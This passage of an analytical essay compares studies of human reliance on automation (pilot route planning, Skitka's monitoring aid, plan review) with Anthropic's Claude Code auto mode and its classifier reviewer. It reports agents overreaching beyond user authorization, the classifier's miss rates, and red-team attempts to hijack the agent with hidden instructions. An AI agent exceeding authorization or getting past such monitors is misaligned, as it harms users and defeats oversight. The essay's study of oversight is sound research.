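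Layton and colleagues trace the difference to what the pilots had to do. Pilots drawing a route leg by leg had to decide where to go next, so they zoomed in and saw how close one of the options came to the storms. Several of them wondered aloud what would happen if the weather moved further north than forecast. Most pilots with a computed route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed clear, and only half of the automatic group displayed the airways at all. Both routes were reasonable, so no pilot made an error. The researchers had not expected pilots to differ on this flight. When designing it, they had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast, as the pilots with the automatic version later did.

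On the San Antonio flight, all thirty pilots looked at the radar, and the groups did not differ significantly in which other displays they opened. If the suggestion had an effect, it was on how they interpreted the displays. Several pilots with the automatic version rejected the western route because of its turbulence and then defaulted to the eastern one, apparently without considering what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The computer had picked the eastern route because no turbulence was forecast there, so checking both routes against the turbulence forecast could only confirm its choice. Running the iPass validator on a plan from the iPass completer has the same weakness.

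Most of the evidence about how pilots read the displays comes from what they said while they worked. The software could record that a pilot had opened the radar map, but not what he concluded from it. A pilot who silently weighed the risk and accepted it would look the same as one who never thought of it.

Another explanation is trust. A pilot cannot search the whole network of airways in his head or work out the fuel burned at each altitude in changing winds. He might accept the computer's route because he assumes it accounts for more than he could. One of the thirty pilots said of the testbed, "It's like delegating responsibility." The automatic group had also received two good suggestions before the poor one appeared.

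But the researchers did not measure trust, and all three versions gave pilots fuel and time figures they could not easily have calculated themselves. To isolate the effect of trust, an experimenter could show the same eastern route to two groups, telling one that a computer had calculated it and the other that a colleague had sketched it. If the first group accepted it more often, trust in the calculation would be a good explanation.

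Layton and colleagues object to the word "overreliance" because most of the pilots generated and compared alternatives before they chose. The word describes the outcome for the four pilots well enough, but it does not explain why they accepted the route. The San Antonio flight is evidence against the idea that they had simply stopped looking. That flight is consistent with a distorted reading of the weather, but pilots who read the weather correctly and trusted the computer more than themselves could have made the same choices.

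The experiment also provides little evidence about timing, which is central to the researchers' view. If an early suggestion does more harm than one the pilot asks for, the automatic group should have done worse than the constraints group. Four pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route and three in the constraints group did, which is hardly a difference. But the comparison isn't fair, because pilots in the constraints group saw the eastern route only if they had asked for no turbulence and no precipitation or had drawn it themselves. At least one asked for light amounts, received the western route and took it. Smith and colleagues do not report how many of the ten pilots in that group saw the eastern route, so the three who chose it may have been a large share of those who saw it.

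### Bainbridge and the loss of practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had made a broader argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which grew out of her work on people who run industrial processes. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then handle rare, difficult cases and do the tiring job of watching the machine until one arises. People keep their skills by using them, but the machine now does the ordinary work that used to provide practice. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, although designers often expect them to need less.

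She also saw a problem in asking people to check a computer that decides faster than they can, or from more information than they can use. The person cannot repeat the calculation and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. The pilots did something similar when they looked at the computer's route on the national map and found nothing wrong with it.

The flight-planning experiment can't test the part of Bainbridge's argument that concerns practice. The pilots had years of experience and trained on the testbed for only about an hour and a half, so lost skill doesn't explain what went wrong on the way to San Antonio. If she is right, pilots who had spent their careers receiving routes from a computer would do worse, because they might not recognize the better route even in the debriefing. Testing whether skills fade this way would take studies of long-term use.

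Her argument and that of Smith, Layton and McCoy also imply different remedies. Training and regular practice would help someone who no longer knows how to plan a route. They would probably do less for a pilot who knows that summer storms in Texas are unpredictable but doesn't think of it while a clean-looking route is on the screen. A display that drew attention to the gap between the storms might be enough for him.

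### The flights on which suggestions helped

Defenders of planning aids can reply that the same software improved plans on the kind of flight it was designed for. On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, a solid line of thunderstorms lay across the route. The storm to the south looked smaller, which made a southern detour tempting, but that side had headwinds and the north had tailwinds. The computer suggested going north. All ten pilots in the automatic group and nine in the constraints group did so, while four of the ten in the sketching group went south (p < 0.044). The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in the sketching group never opened the wind map, so they did not know about the headwinds.

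Drawing routes by hand was also hard work. On the San Antonio flight, two pilots in the sketching group each made six attempts before settling on a route. Another pilot was fully involved in the planning but still found a poor route on his own, going all the way around the storms to the east and using 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Layton and colleagues accept much of this reply. They rated every plan on the other three flights as acceptable, whichever version the pilot had used, and they reject the principle that designers should limit automation to keep people involved.

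Whether the benefits are worth the risk depends on how often the suggestions are bad and how much harm a bad one does. A rough calculation with the pilots' results gives an idea of the scale. On a flight like the one to Joliet, automatic suggestions would spare four pilots in ten a loss of eight minutes, an average of 3.2 minutes per flight. On a flight like the one to San Antonio, they would lead three more pilots in ten to choose a poor route. Let $q$ be the share of flights on which the suggestion is bad, and $C$ the harm of flying a poor route, expressed in minutes of delay. The suggestions are worth having as long as

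$$3.2\,(1-q) > 0.3\,q\,C.$$

If one suggestion in a hundred is bad, suggestions are worth having unless a poor route is worse than a delay of about 1,050 minutes (17.5 hours). If one in ten is bad, the limit falls to 96 minutes. An airline might well consider a path between two severe thunderstorms worse than either delay. But a real crew could turn away if the gap began to close, which would reduce the harm.

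These figures come from groups of only ten pilots, and neither flight was typical. The researchers expected many pilots in the sketching group to go the wrong way around the storms near Joliet, and they expected the automatic suggestion to mislead pilots near San Antonio. Four hand-picked flights can't show how often each situation arises in practice. An airline could estimate this by checking a large sample of the computer's past suggestions against the weather that followed. The estimate would hold only while conditions stayed similar, which limits its usefulness because the tool's worst failures come in situations that nobody anticipated.

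The reply is therefore a good argument for having the computer search for routes, but a weaker one for relying on the pilot to catch its mistakes. On the way to Joliet, the computer's route was the efficient one, and all ten pilots in the automatic group went the same way around the storms, compared with six of the ten in the sketching group. Near San Antonio, the computer's route was poor, and six of the ten pilots who received it avoided it, compared with nine of the ten who had to draw their own. The pilot and the computer together did no better on either flight than the better of the two would have done alone.

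Layton and colleagues suggested a design that might keep the benefit of the computer's search without showing the pilot only one route. The computer would show the best route on each side of the storm, so the pilot would have to study the weather to choose. They did not test this design, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and overlook a better one the computer had missed.

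## The case for giving routine approvals to an automated reviewer

The pilots judged one route at a time, but people who work with AI agents often face a stream of much smaller decisions. A coding agent, for example, is a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Before many of these actions, it may stop and show an approval prompt, which asks the person to allow or refuse that action.

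Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post about the company's coding agent, argues that approval prompts stop working because, after enough of them, people no longer pay close attention to what they approve. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Bainbridge had similarly argued that industrial operators can't stay attentive for long to a display on which little happens, so an automatic alarm has to monitor for rare faults. Anthropic likewise gives most of the monitoring to a separate automated reviewer, which handles routine actions so that people can focus on plans and the few actions that need a decision. In August 2026 the company began making this arrangement, auto mode, the default.

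### How prompts, plans and the reviewer fit together

The automated reviewer is a separate language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic's product documentation page *permission modes* explains who decides what. The outline below omits rules that users add themselves.

| What the agent is about to do | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | goes ahead | goes ahead |
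| Edit a file in the project | person decides | goes ahead |
| Run a command that changes something, or use the network | person decides | classifier decides |
| Start work on a plan it has drafted for approval | person decides | person decides |

The classifier is a learned checker and has no domain model of the kind VAL uses. It assesses whether the user has authorized the next action, based on the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from this input so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. A fast first pass, set to block when in doubt, clears most actions, and a slower pass examines the rest. Anthropic found that when dangerous actions still got through, the classifier had usually identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said earlier for consent.

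Most blocked actions never reach the person. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually looks for a safer way to do the job, though it may ask the person instead. Approval prompts resume only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

A person can also review a plan before the work starts. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the project's files until the person approves. The person can send the plan back with comments, approve it and check every edit, or approve it and switch to auto mode. Someone who picks auto mode may read nothing more until the job is finished.

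### What a high approval rate can show

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which interprets this as a sign that many people click by reflex.

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show how carefully users review prompts. If three prompts in a hundred should be refused, a perfectly careful user will approve 97%, but if only one in a hundred should be, a user with that rate is refusing too often. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have improved, or the people who often refused may have moved to another mode.

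Anthropic's data on settings show more clearly that people want fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have switched them off at some point or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. But people who want fewer prompts may still read the ones they get.

Better evidence that people don't read approval prompts comes from outside the company. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close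 review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This may be because heavy users both hear of more problems and see more prompts, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes because they were in a hurry.

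These are self-reports, and approving a harmless command without close review may be sensible. People can also supervise an agent without reading prompts. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a usage study in which experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often. To test whether people miss dangerous actions, a study has to include some.

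### Testers and classifier on the same commands

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid participants whom it describes as professional testers. A research vendor hired them for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

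The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught 6, so both caught the other 137.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

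One might hope that a person would catch some of what the classifier misses. If the misses were independent, so that a command the classifier allowed was no harder for a person to spot than any other, the two together would catch

$$1 - (1 - 0.890)(1 - 0.136) \approx 0.905,$$

or about 90.5%. The actual figure was lower. At least one of the two caught 943 commands, which is 89.6%. Independence would lead one to expect about 16 commands that only the tester refused, and there were 6. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, a difference too large to put down to chance if each tester's decision counts as a separate observation (p < 0.01 by a chi-squared test).

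It was already doubtful that a person's errors would be independent of a classifier's. Both judge a command largely from its text, and some dangerous commands may look ordinary to both. A person may also pay less attention to a command that they know has passed a check, since they have less reason to read it. These testers had no automated reviewer to rely on, so the half a percentage point that people added here could shrink in practice.

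The experiment only partly supports the fatigue explanation. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But testers were already approving about 83% of the commands early on, before they had much time to tire. Some of the fall may also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who approve without reading get through prompts faster. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the test.

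The testers may have been careless from the start because they had no code of their own to lose. In the Blocksworld experiment with GPT-4, where mistakes cost people money, few accepted a wrong suggestion. Or the testers may have read the commands without understanding what they would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 incident reports partly to user review. In 80 of them the user had allowed actions in advance, but in 31 the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the user's files. If unclear prompts cause most of the misses, clearer ones might help, and studies of how to display an agent's activity can test this.

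People have done much better in another setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. The group that had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 13.6%, because buying unwanted insurance is not a destructive command. But the group saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, which suggests that the low rate among Anthropic's testers is due in large part to their prompts and surroundings.

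### How often the classifier blocks safe actions

A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so the 89% means little without the rate at which the classifier blocks safe ones. The August article doesn't report that rate. The closest figure is from March, when Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

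In the same round of tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone further than the user wanted. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. These cases also can't be used to compare the classifier with people, because Anthropic collected them partly from sessions where an employee had refused the action. Anthropic called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and recommended it mainly to people who would otherwise turn the prompts off.

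The classifier did far worse when outsiders tested it on ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent tasks that made the user's aim clear but not the exact target or the level of risk. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues see no contradiction with Anthropic's results, since they chose unusually ambiguous tasks, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. But the 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands, and a reviewer may catch a much smaller share when the danger depends on what the user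 meant.

### A company testing its own product

Vorwerck (2026) says in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic's website, that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It designed the comparison with testers and reported it in a product announcement, without the individual results others would need to check the analysis.

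Outside firms have also tested Anthropic's classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In an evaluation by another firm, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. However, Anthropic arranged both tests, and neither compared the classifier with people. The classifier could also make little difference in the hijacking test, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the extra safeguards off.

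Evidence from ordinary use avoids the artificial setting of the tester study. Anthropic took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged and had a language model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, which could explain much of the gap. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions include more work that could cause serious harm, and they would have a higher rate of it even if people and the classifier were equally good reviewers.

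### Why people reject plans more often

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic concludes that people examine plans more closely, and these rates are its best evidence for directing people's attention to plans.

People may reject a sound plan because they want a different approach or have just thought of another requirement, and the approval menu offers "keep planning" as a way to ask for such changes. The students who used iPass deleted many valid courses from its suggestions for similar reasons. People who use plan mode may also be the ones who most want to discuss the work before it starts. A plan also gives them more to react to. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts plans among the most informative things that agents ask people to approve, and single-line commands among the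 least.

People who send back 39% of plans, whatever their reasons, do not seem to be clicking by reflex, but they may still miss faults. Most of the pilots who accepted the poor route towards San Antonio had looked at alternatives first. Anthropic tested people on dangerous commands but not on flawed plans. The same method would work for plans if an experimenter inserted a known fault into one and counted how many people sent it back for that reason. The 39% figure measures how often people want something different, and the share of bad plans they approve will remain unknown until someone runs that test.

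### The reviewer as a new object of over-reliance

Auto mode also gives people something new to trust. An action that runs without interruption resembles an empty list of violations from a validator. The user may assume the action was safe and wanted, when the classifier may have missed a problem or never reviewed it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported agents that respected every permission boundary and still did more than anyone had asked. A user who expects the reviewer to catch this may write vaguer requests or hand over riskier work, and a comparison on fixed commands can't detect that change in behaviour.

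The exceptions that do reach a person may not get careful attention either. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, and the classifier catches 89% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of safe ones. In 10,000 actions, it would block about 9 dangerous ones and 40 safe ones. Someone who reviewed those blocks would find that about four in five were false alarms, and might start approving them by habit too. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different tests.

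Yan's study included a group in which a language model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the person. It sent on ten of the 18, including all seven cases of overreach. People then approved 46.1% of that overreach, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. The difference is small for groups of 44 and 34 people, but it gives no sign that having fewer prompts made anyone more careful. If the system had simply blocked what the model flagged, it would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the task required. The person therefore rescued useful work and caught no extra errors. (Some participants may really have wanted the insurance, which Yan would still count as overreach.)

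Letting people write rules in advance did not solve the problem. A third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action and picked "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the overreach. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

Anthropic's strongest reply is that without auto mode, people seldom review actions carefully. For the quarter of sessions that start with permission checks off, even a reviewer that misses one dangerous action in six is a large improvement. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice depends on users recognizing which changes are high-stakes and still being able to read the commands. Bainbridge's point about lost practice applies here, since people who leave routine commands to the classifier will be less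 used to reading commands when an important one comes up.

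## Do people catch the errors that an automated check lets through?

Anthropic would like people to give less attention to single commands and more to plans. That makes sense if people can find faults in a plan and keep looking for them after an automated check has passed it. Researchers have tested both, though not with a plan validator.

### Six plans from an agent

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 paid online participants an agent that wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. About half of the participants could edit the plan before the agent started. Within each half, some could correct the agent's actions one by one, and the rest had to accept them. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people, none of which had an automated check.

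The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was sound and three where it was faulty. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The table shows how many of the 127 people who could not edit the plan answered no. The last column gives the agent's success rate in the group that could not intervene at all.

| Task | Fault in the plan | People who distrusted the plan | Agent succeeded alone |
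|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros and sell dollars | two transactions in one step | 16% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | no step for finding the full card number | 16% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | last step matches no available action | 6% | 44% |
| Set alarms | none | 4% | 95% |
| Book flights | none | 15% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | none | 19% | 6% |

Signal detection theory, a standard way to measure how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, uses a hit rate $H$ and a false-alarm rate $F$. Here $H$ is the share of faulty plans that people distrusted, and $F$ is the share of sound plans that they distrusted. Averaged over the three plans of each kind, $H$ is about 12.7%, and so is $F$. If a share $p$ of all plans is faulty, the probability that a distrusted plan is faulty is

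$$\frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F},$$

which is simply $p$ when $H$ and $F$ are equal. Knowing that a participant distrusted a plan therefore gave no information about whether it was faulty. Someone who distrusted one plan in eight at random would have done just as well.

The exact match is partly luck, because the rates varied a good deal from plan to plan. But across all four groups, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was 0.056, which is close to zero. He and colleagues also gave each person a point for trusting a sound plan or distrusting a faulty one, and the average was 0.50 per plan, the same score a person would get by trusting all six plans.

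All three faulty plans belonged to tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, two of them involving money. Participants who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less (a correlation of −0.29), so one would expect them to distrust the faulty plans more for that reason alone.

Some of the faults were hard to see. The agent turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action. In the currency plan, buying euros and selling dollars were in the same step, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The plan mentions both transactions and looks complete, so a reader could find the fault only by remembering the rule from the tutorial. A validator could find it by matching every step to the list of available actions, and the same test would probably expose the useless last step of the repair plan.

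Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Some split the overloaded step in the currency plan, and the agent completed both transactions for about one in nine of the people who could edit and for none of those who couldn't. But editing also significantly lowered He and colleagues' quality ratings for the repair plan and all three sound plans. A plan with the top rating can't improve, so these ratings could only fall. The damage did affect results for the alarms, though, where the agent's success rate was 92% without editing and 78% with it. People who can't tell sound plans from faulty ones will spend much of their effort on plans that need no repair.

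He et al. found no significant difference between the agent's average success rate across all six tasks when it worked alone (54%) and when people could intervene in both the plan and the actions (56%).

### Faulty plans that worked

The last column of the table shows a problem with this experiment. The agent paid off the credit card correctly in 78% of the runs without human involvement, although the researchers had classified its plan as faulty. It almost never arranged the right trip to Japan, although that plan was sound, because it usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants had said whether they expected a correct outcome, and those who trusted the credit card plan were usually right. The researchers still scored their trust as miscalibrated.

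He and colleagues write in their appendix that the agent could not carry out the credit card task correctly without the full card number. This is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 78%. Perhaps the simulation accepted the last five digits.

One can sort the tasks by outcome instead. In the group that could not intervene at all, the agent failed more often than not on the currency, repair and Japan tasks, and 11%, 10% and 19% of people had distrusted those plans. It usually succeeded with the credit card, the alarms and the flights, and 21%, 6% and 13% had distrusted those. Both averages are about 13%. The researchers' classification was therefore unfair to some participants, but people were no better at predicting which plans would work than at spotting the ones with faults. (Nobody could have predicted the wrong itinerary from the plan, so the fair expectation for that task was success.)

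An unreliable answer key can also distort how much a tool appears to help. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people classified medical images with and without help from an AI model. The help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the original labels. The gain was about half as large, from 78.4% to 80.8%, when they were scored against an independent radiologist standard on the 27 unambiguous cases.

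He and colleagues also asked people afterward whether they trusted the execution, which people judged somewhat more accurately than the plan. In the group that could not intervene, 11% had distrusted the currency plan, but 48% distrusted its execution, which had always failed. Overall, trust in the execution correlated at 0.26 with the plan's quality, compared with 0.056 for trust in the plan. A missing transaction is probably easier to notice among the results than in a plan that mentions it.

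He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution brought more consistent benefits than involvement in planning, mainly because some participants corrected the itinerary for Japan. This casts doubt on the idea that people should concentrate on plans. But the participants supervised only six short tasks, and people who approve actions all day may be less alert. A programmer who reviews a plan for their own code also knows much more about the code than these participants knew about the agent's rules.

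### A monitor that misses events

The participants in that experiment judged plans that nobody had checked. The psychologist Linda Skitka tested how a check affects people's own search for errors by running a simple flight simulation with and without an automated monitor. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes her experiment in detail. The same design and figures appear in Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), a press account of a 1999 article by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick.

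Eighty students each worked through eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in position, which took up most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. If they did not respond to a gauge within ten seconds, it returned to normal and they had missed the event.

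Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka had told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
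| Events missed, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Total correct out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. (In her discussion, Skitka says that the aided students handled 65% of these events correctly, but her averages give 59%.) Both groups faced the same events and had the information on their screens, so the difference must come from having the aid, and nearly all of the aided students' misses were therefore omission errors.

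On average, the students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although a glance at the map or gauges would have shown that each was wrong. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the aid raised students' total score by about five points. They gained about 11.2 points on the events it handled correctly, but lost about 2.3 on the events it failed to announce and 3.9 on its wrong instructions. A designer who looked only at the total would have no reason to suspect that students had become much worse at noticing what the aid missed.

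Students with the aid did not perform significantly better with the joystick, and they reported that the experiment was just as difficult and took as much effort. Any attention they may have saved on the gauges did not improve the rest of their work. This weighs against the RADAR builders' expectation that a checker would free people's attention for harder work.

The students relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. It was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but their average estimate for each was about 82%. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44). Those who estimated more failures by the aid tended to make fewer errors, but this may only mean that the students who caught the failures knew about more of them.

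Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 new students, who used the same simulation with the aid. Some worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, and some received training that either required them to check the aid's instructions or explained omission and commission errors. The explanation reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but none of the remedies significantly reduced the number of unannounced events they missed. This makes sense because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while nothing on the screen prompts them to look for an event the aid fails to announce.

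### Competition for attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, seeks a common explanation for such errors in how people divide their attention. They found that people become complacent about an automated task when they are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with it for attention. On this account, Skitka's students missed gauge events because the joystick needed constant attention and the automation seemed to be handling the gauges.

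This fits the pairs' disappointing results. The second student was supposed to help watch for events but also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, so both members of a pair had a task that competed with the gauges. Skitka designed the problems to stand in for a co-pilot's other duties. An experiment without the joystick and the multiplication could test the explanation more directly. If attention explains the omissions, most of them should disappear when people only have to watch.

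This shift of attention can be sensible. When an aid announces 94 of every 100 events, someone who also watches the gauges will find at most six more, and has to keep looking away from the joystick to do so. Ignoring the gauges does little harm if the aid rarely misses anything important. But the students with the aid missed events and did not do measurably better with the joystick.

A student checking a degree plan at a desk has fewer distractions and can view the plan for longer than ten seconds, so a "valid" message might do less harm there than the monitoring aid did in the simulation. The simulation more closely resembles the situation of a programmer who starts an agent, switches to another job and assumes that a reviewer will stop anything dangerous. Skitka's aid failed to announce an event, whereas a validator explicitly reports that the plan has passed. That may discourage checking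 more strongly, but this experiment did not test it.

Lack of attention is also unlikely to explain every error. Someone who follows a wrong instruction may have skipped the gauges, looked at them without taking in what they showed, or read them and believed the aid instead. The pilots on the simulated flight to San Antonio had all looked at the radar. A reason to doubt what the computer proposed would help people like them more than extra time to look.

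### Emissions figures with planted errors

It is easier to test how quickly people come to rely on a machine, and whether money makes them more careful, with a large number of people. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Workers saw a table and a value "according to the AI" on each screen, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared the values themselves, so they knew where every error was.

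Each person checked ten tables. The values for the first three were either all correct or all wrong, and the next seven, which counted towards the results, included four errors. Beck and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how many of these errors the two groups accepted. This is some evidence against the idea that people become careless as soon as a tool has been right a few times, but three tables are too few to show what happens after hundreds.

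Half of the workers could also earn a 75 pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no meaningful effect either. This makes it less likely that money explains why participants in the Blocksworld experiment with GPT-4 were more careful than Anthropic's testers, although a small bonus that only one in ten people will receive is a weak incentive.

Another condition shows the risk of judging people only by the errors they catch. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one. They accepted more wrong values than the others did, and Beck and colleagues present this in their abstract as a harmful mental shortcut. But these workers also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028), though the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics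 and time spent. The extra typing made workers less willing to reject values without making them worse at telling correct values from wrong ones.

People's general attitudes better predicted their performance. Those who viewed AI and automation favourably accepted more wrong values and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. The researchers measured these attitudes a week earlier, so the task can't have shaped the answers. However, only 1,230 of the workers had answered the survey, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affect how well they read a table.

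People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of the misspelled numbers and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the values that broke a definition in the instructions, although the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of people accepted a correct value that looked wrong to anyone who did not know the two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

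Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show that the supposedly AI-generated answers caused people to miss errors. People may have missed them because the tables were hard to read. But the types of error still matter for automated checks, because software could easily detect a number that appears nowhere in the table or comes from the wrong column. If a check removed these errors, the ones left would be those that people usually miss. A person's catch rate would then fall even if they read every table as carefully as before.

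People may catch a smaller share of errors after a check is added because the remaining errors are harder to catch, and an experimenter who compares catch rates before and after can mistake this for lower vigilance. Skitka avoided this problem by comparing the two groups on the same six events.

### How good a check has to be

A check can make people less careful and still reduce the number of errors that get through. Let $s$ be the share of errors that the check catches, and $h_0$ the share that a person would find without it. Let $h_1$ be the share of the remaining errors that the person finds after the check has passed the plan. Assume for simplicity that people correct every error the check reports.

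Without the check, a share $1-h_0$ of the errors gets through. With it, an error gets through only if the check misses it and the person then misses it too. The check therefore reduces the total only if

$$(1-s)(1-h_1) < 1-h_0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad s > \frac{h_0-h_1}{1-h_1}.$$

Suppose a person finds 80% of errors when working alone, but only 20% of those that remain after a check. Then $s$ must be greater than $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. The next table shows how many of 100 errors would get through. For comparison, it includes a person who stays as vigilant as before and finds the remaining errors just as easily.

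| Share the check catches | Errors that get through if the person finds 20% of the rest | Errors that get through if the person still finds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No check | not applicable | 20 |
| 50% | 40 | 10 |
| 75% | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 2 |

If people become four times as likely to miss an error when they rely on an automated check, a check that catches half of all errors doubles the number that get through. It would have halved that number if people had stayed as vigilant as before. A check that catches 75% lets through as many errors as having no check. A tool can therefore pass every test of its accuracy and still make plans worse.

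If the check alone catches at least as many errors as the person would have ($s \geq h_0$), the total number of missed errors cannot rise even if people stop looking. Anthropic's classifier meets this condition for plainly dangerous commands, since it blocked 89% of them and the testers refused only 14%. A check on emissions figures that caught every misspelled or misplaced number would also meet it if the four types of error in Beck and colleagues' experiment were equally common. The check would then find 75% of the errors, while people working without it would find about 67%.

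The aid in Skitka's study came close to the break-even point. Students without it noticed 97% of the six test events, and students with it noticed 59%, which puts the break-even value of $s$ at about 93%. The aid announced 94% of events. By this calculation, about 2.4 events in 100 would go unnoticed with the aid and 3 without it, so lost vigilance would cancel nearly all of the aid's benefit.

The students' actual scores favour the aid more clearly, because it also indicated which button to press. Skitka counted any response to a test event as noticing it, whereas the total score required the right response. The formula also leaves out wrong instructions, although the students lost more points to these than to the missed events. For a validator, the equivalent of a wrong instruction would be a false alarm that makes someone change a good plan.

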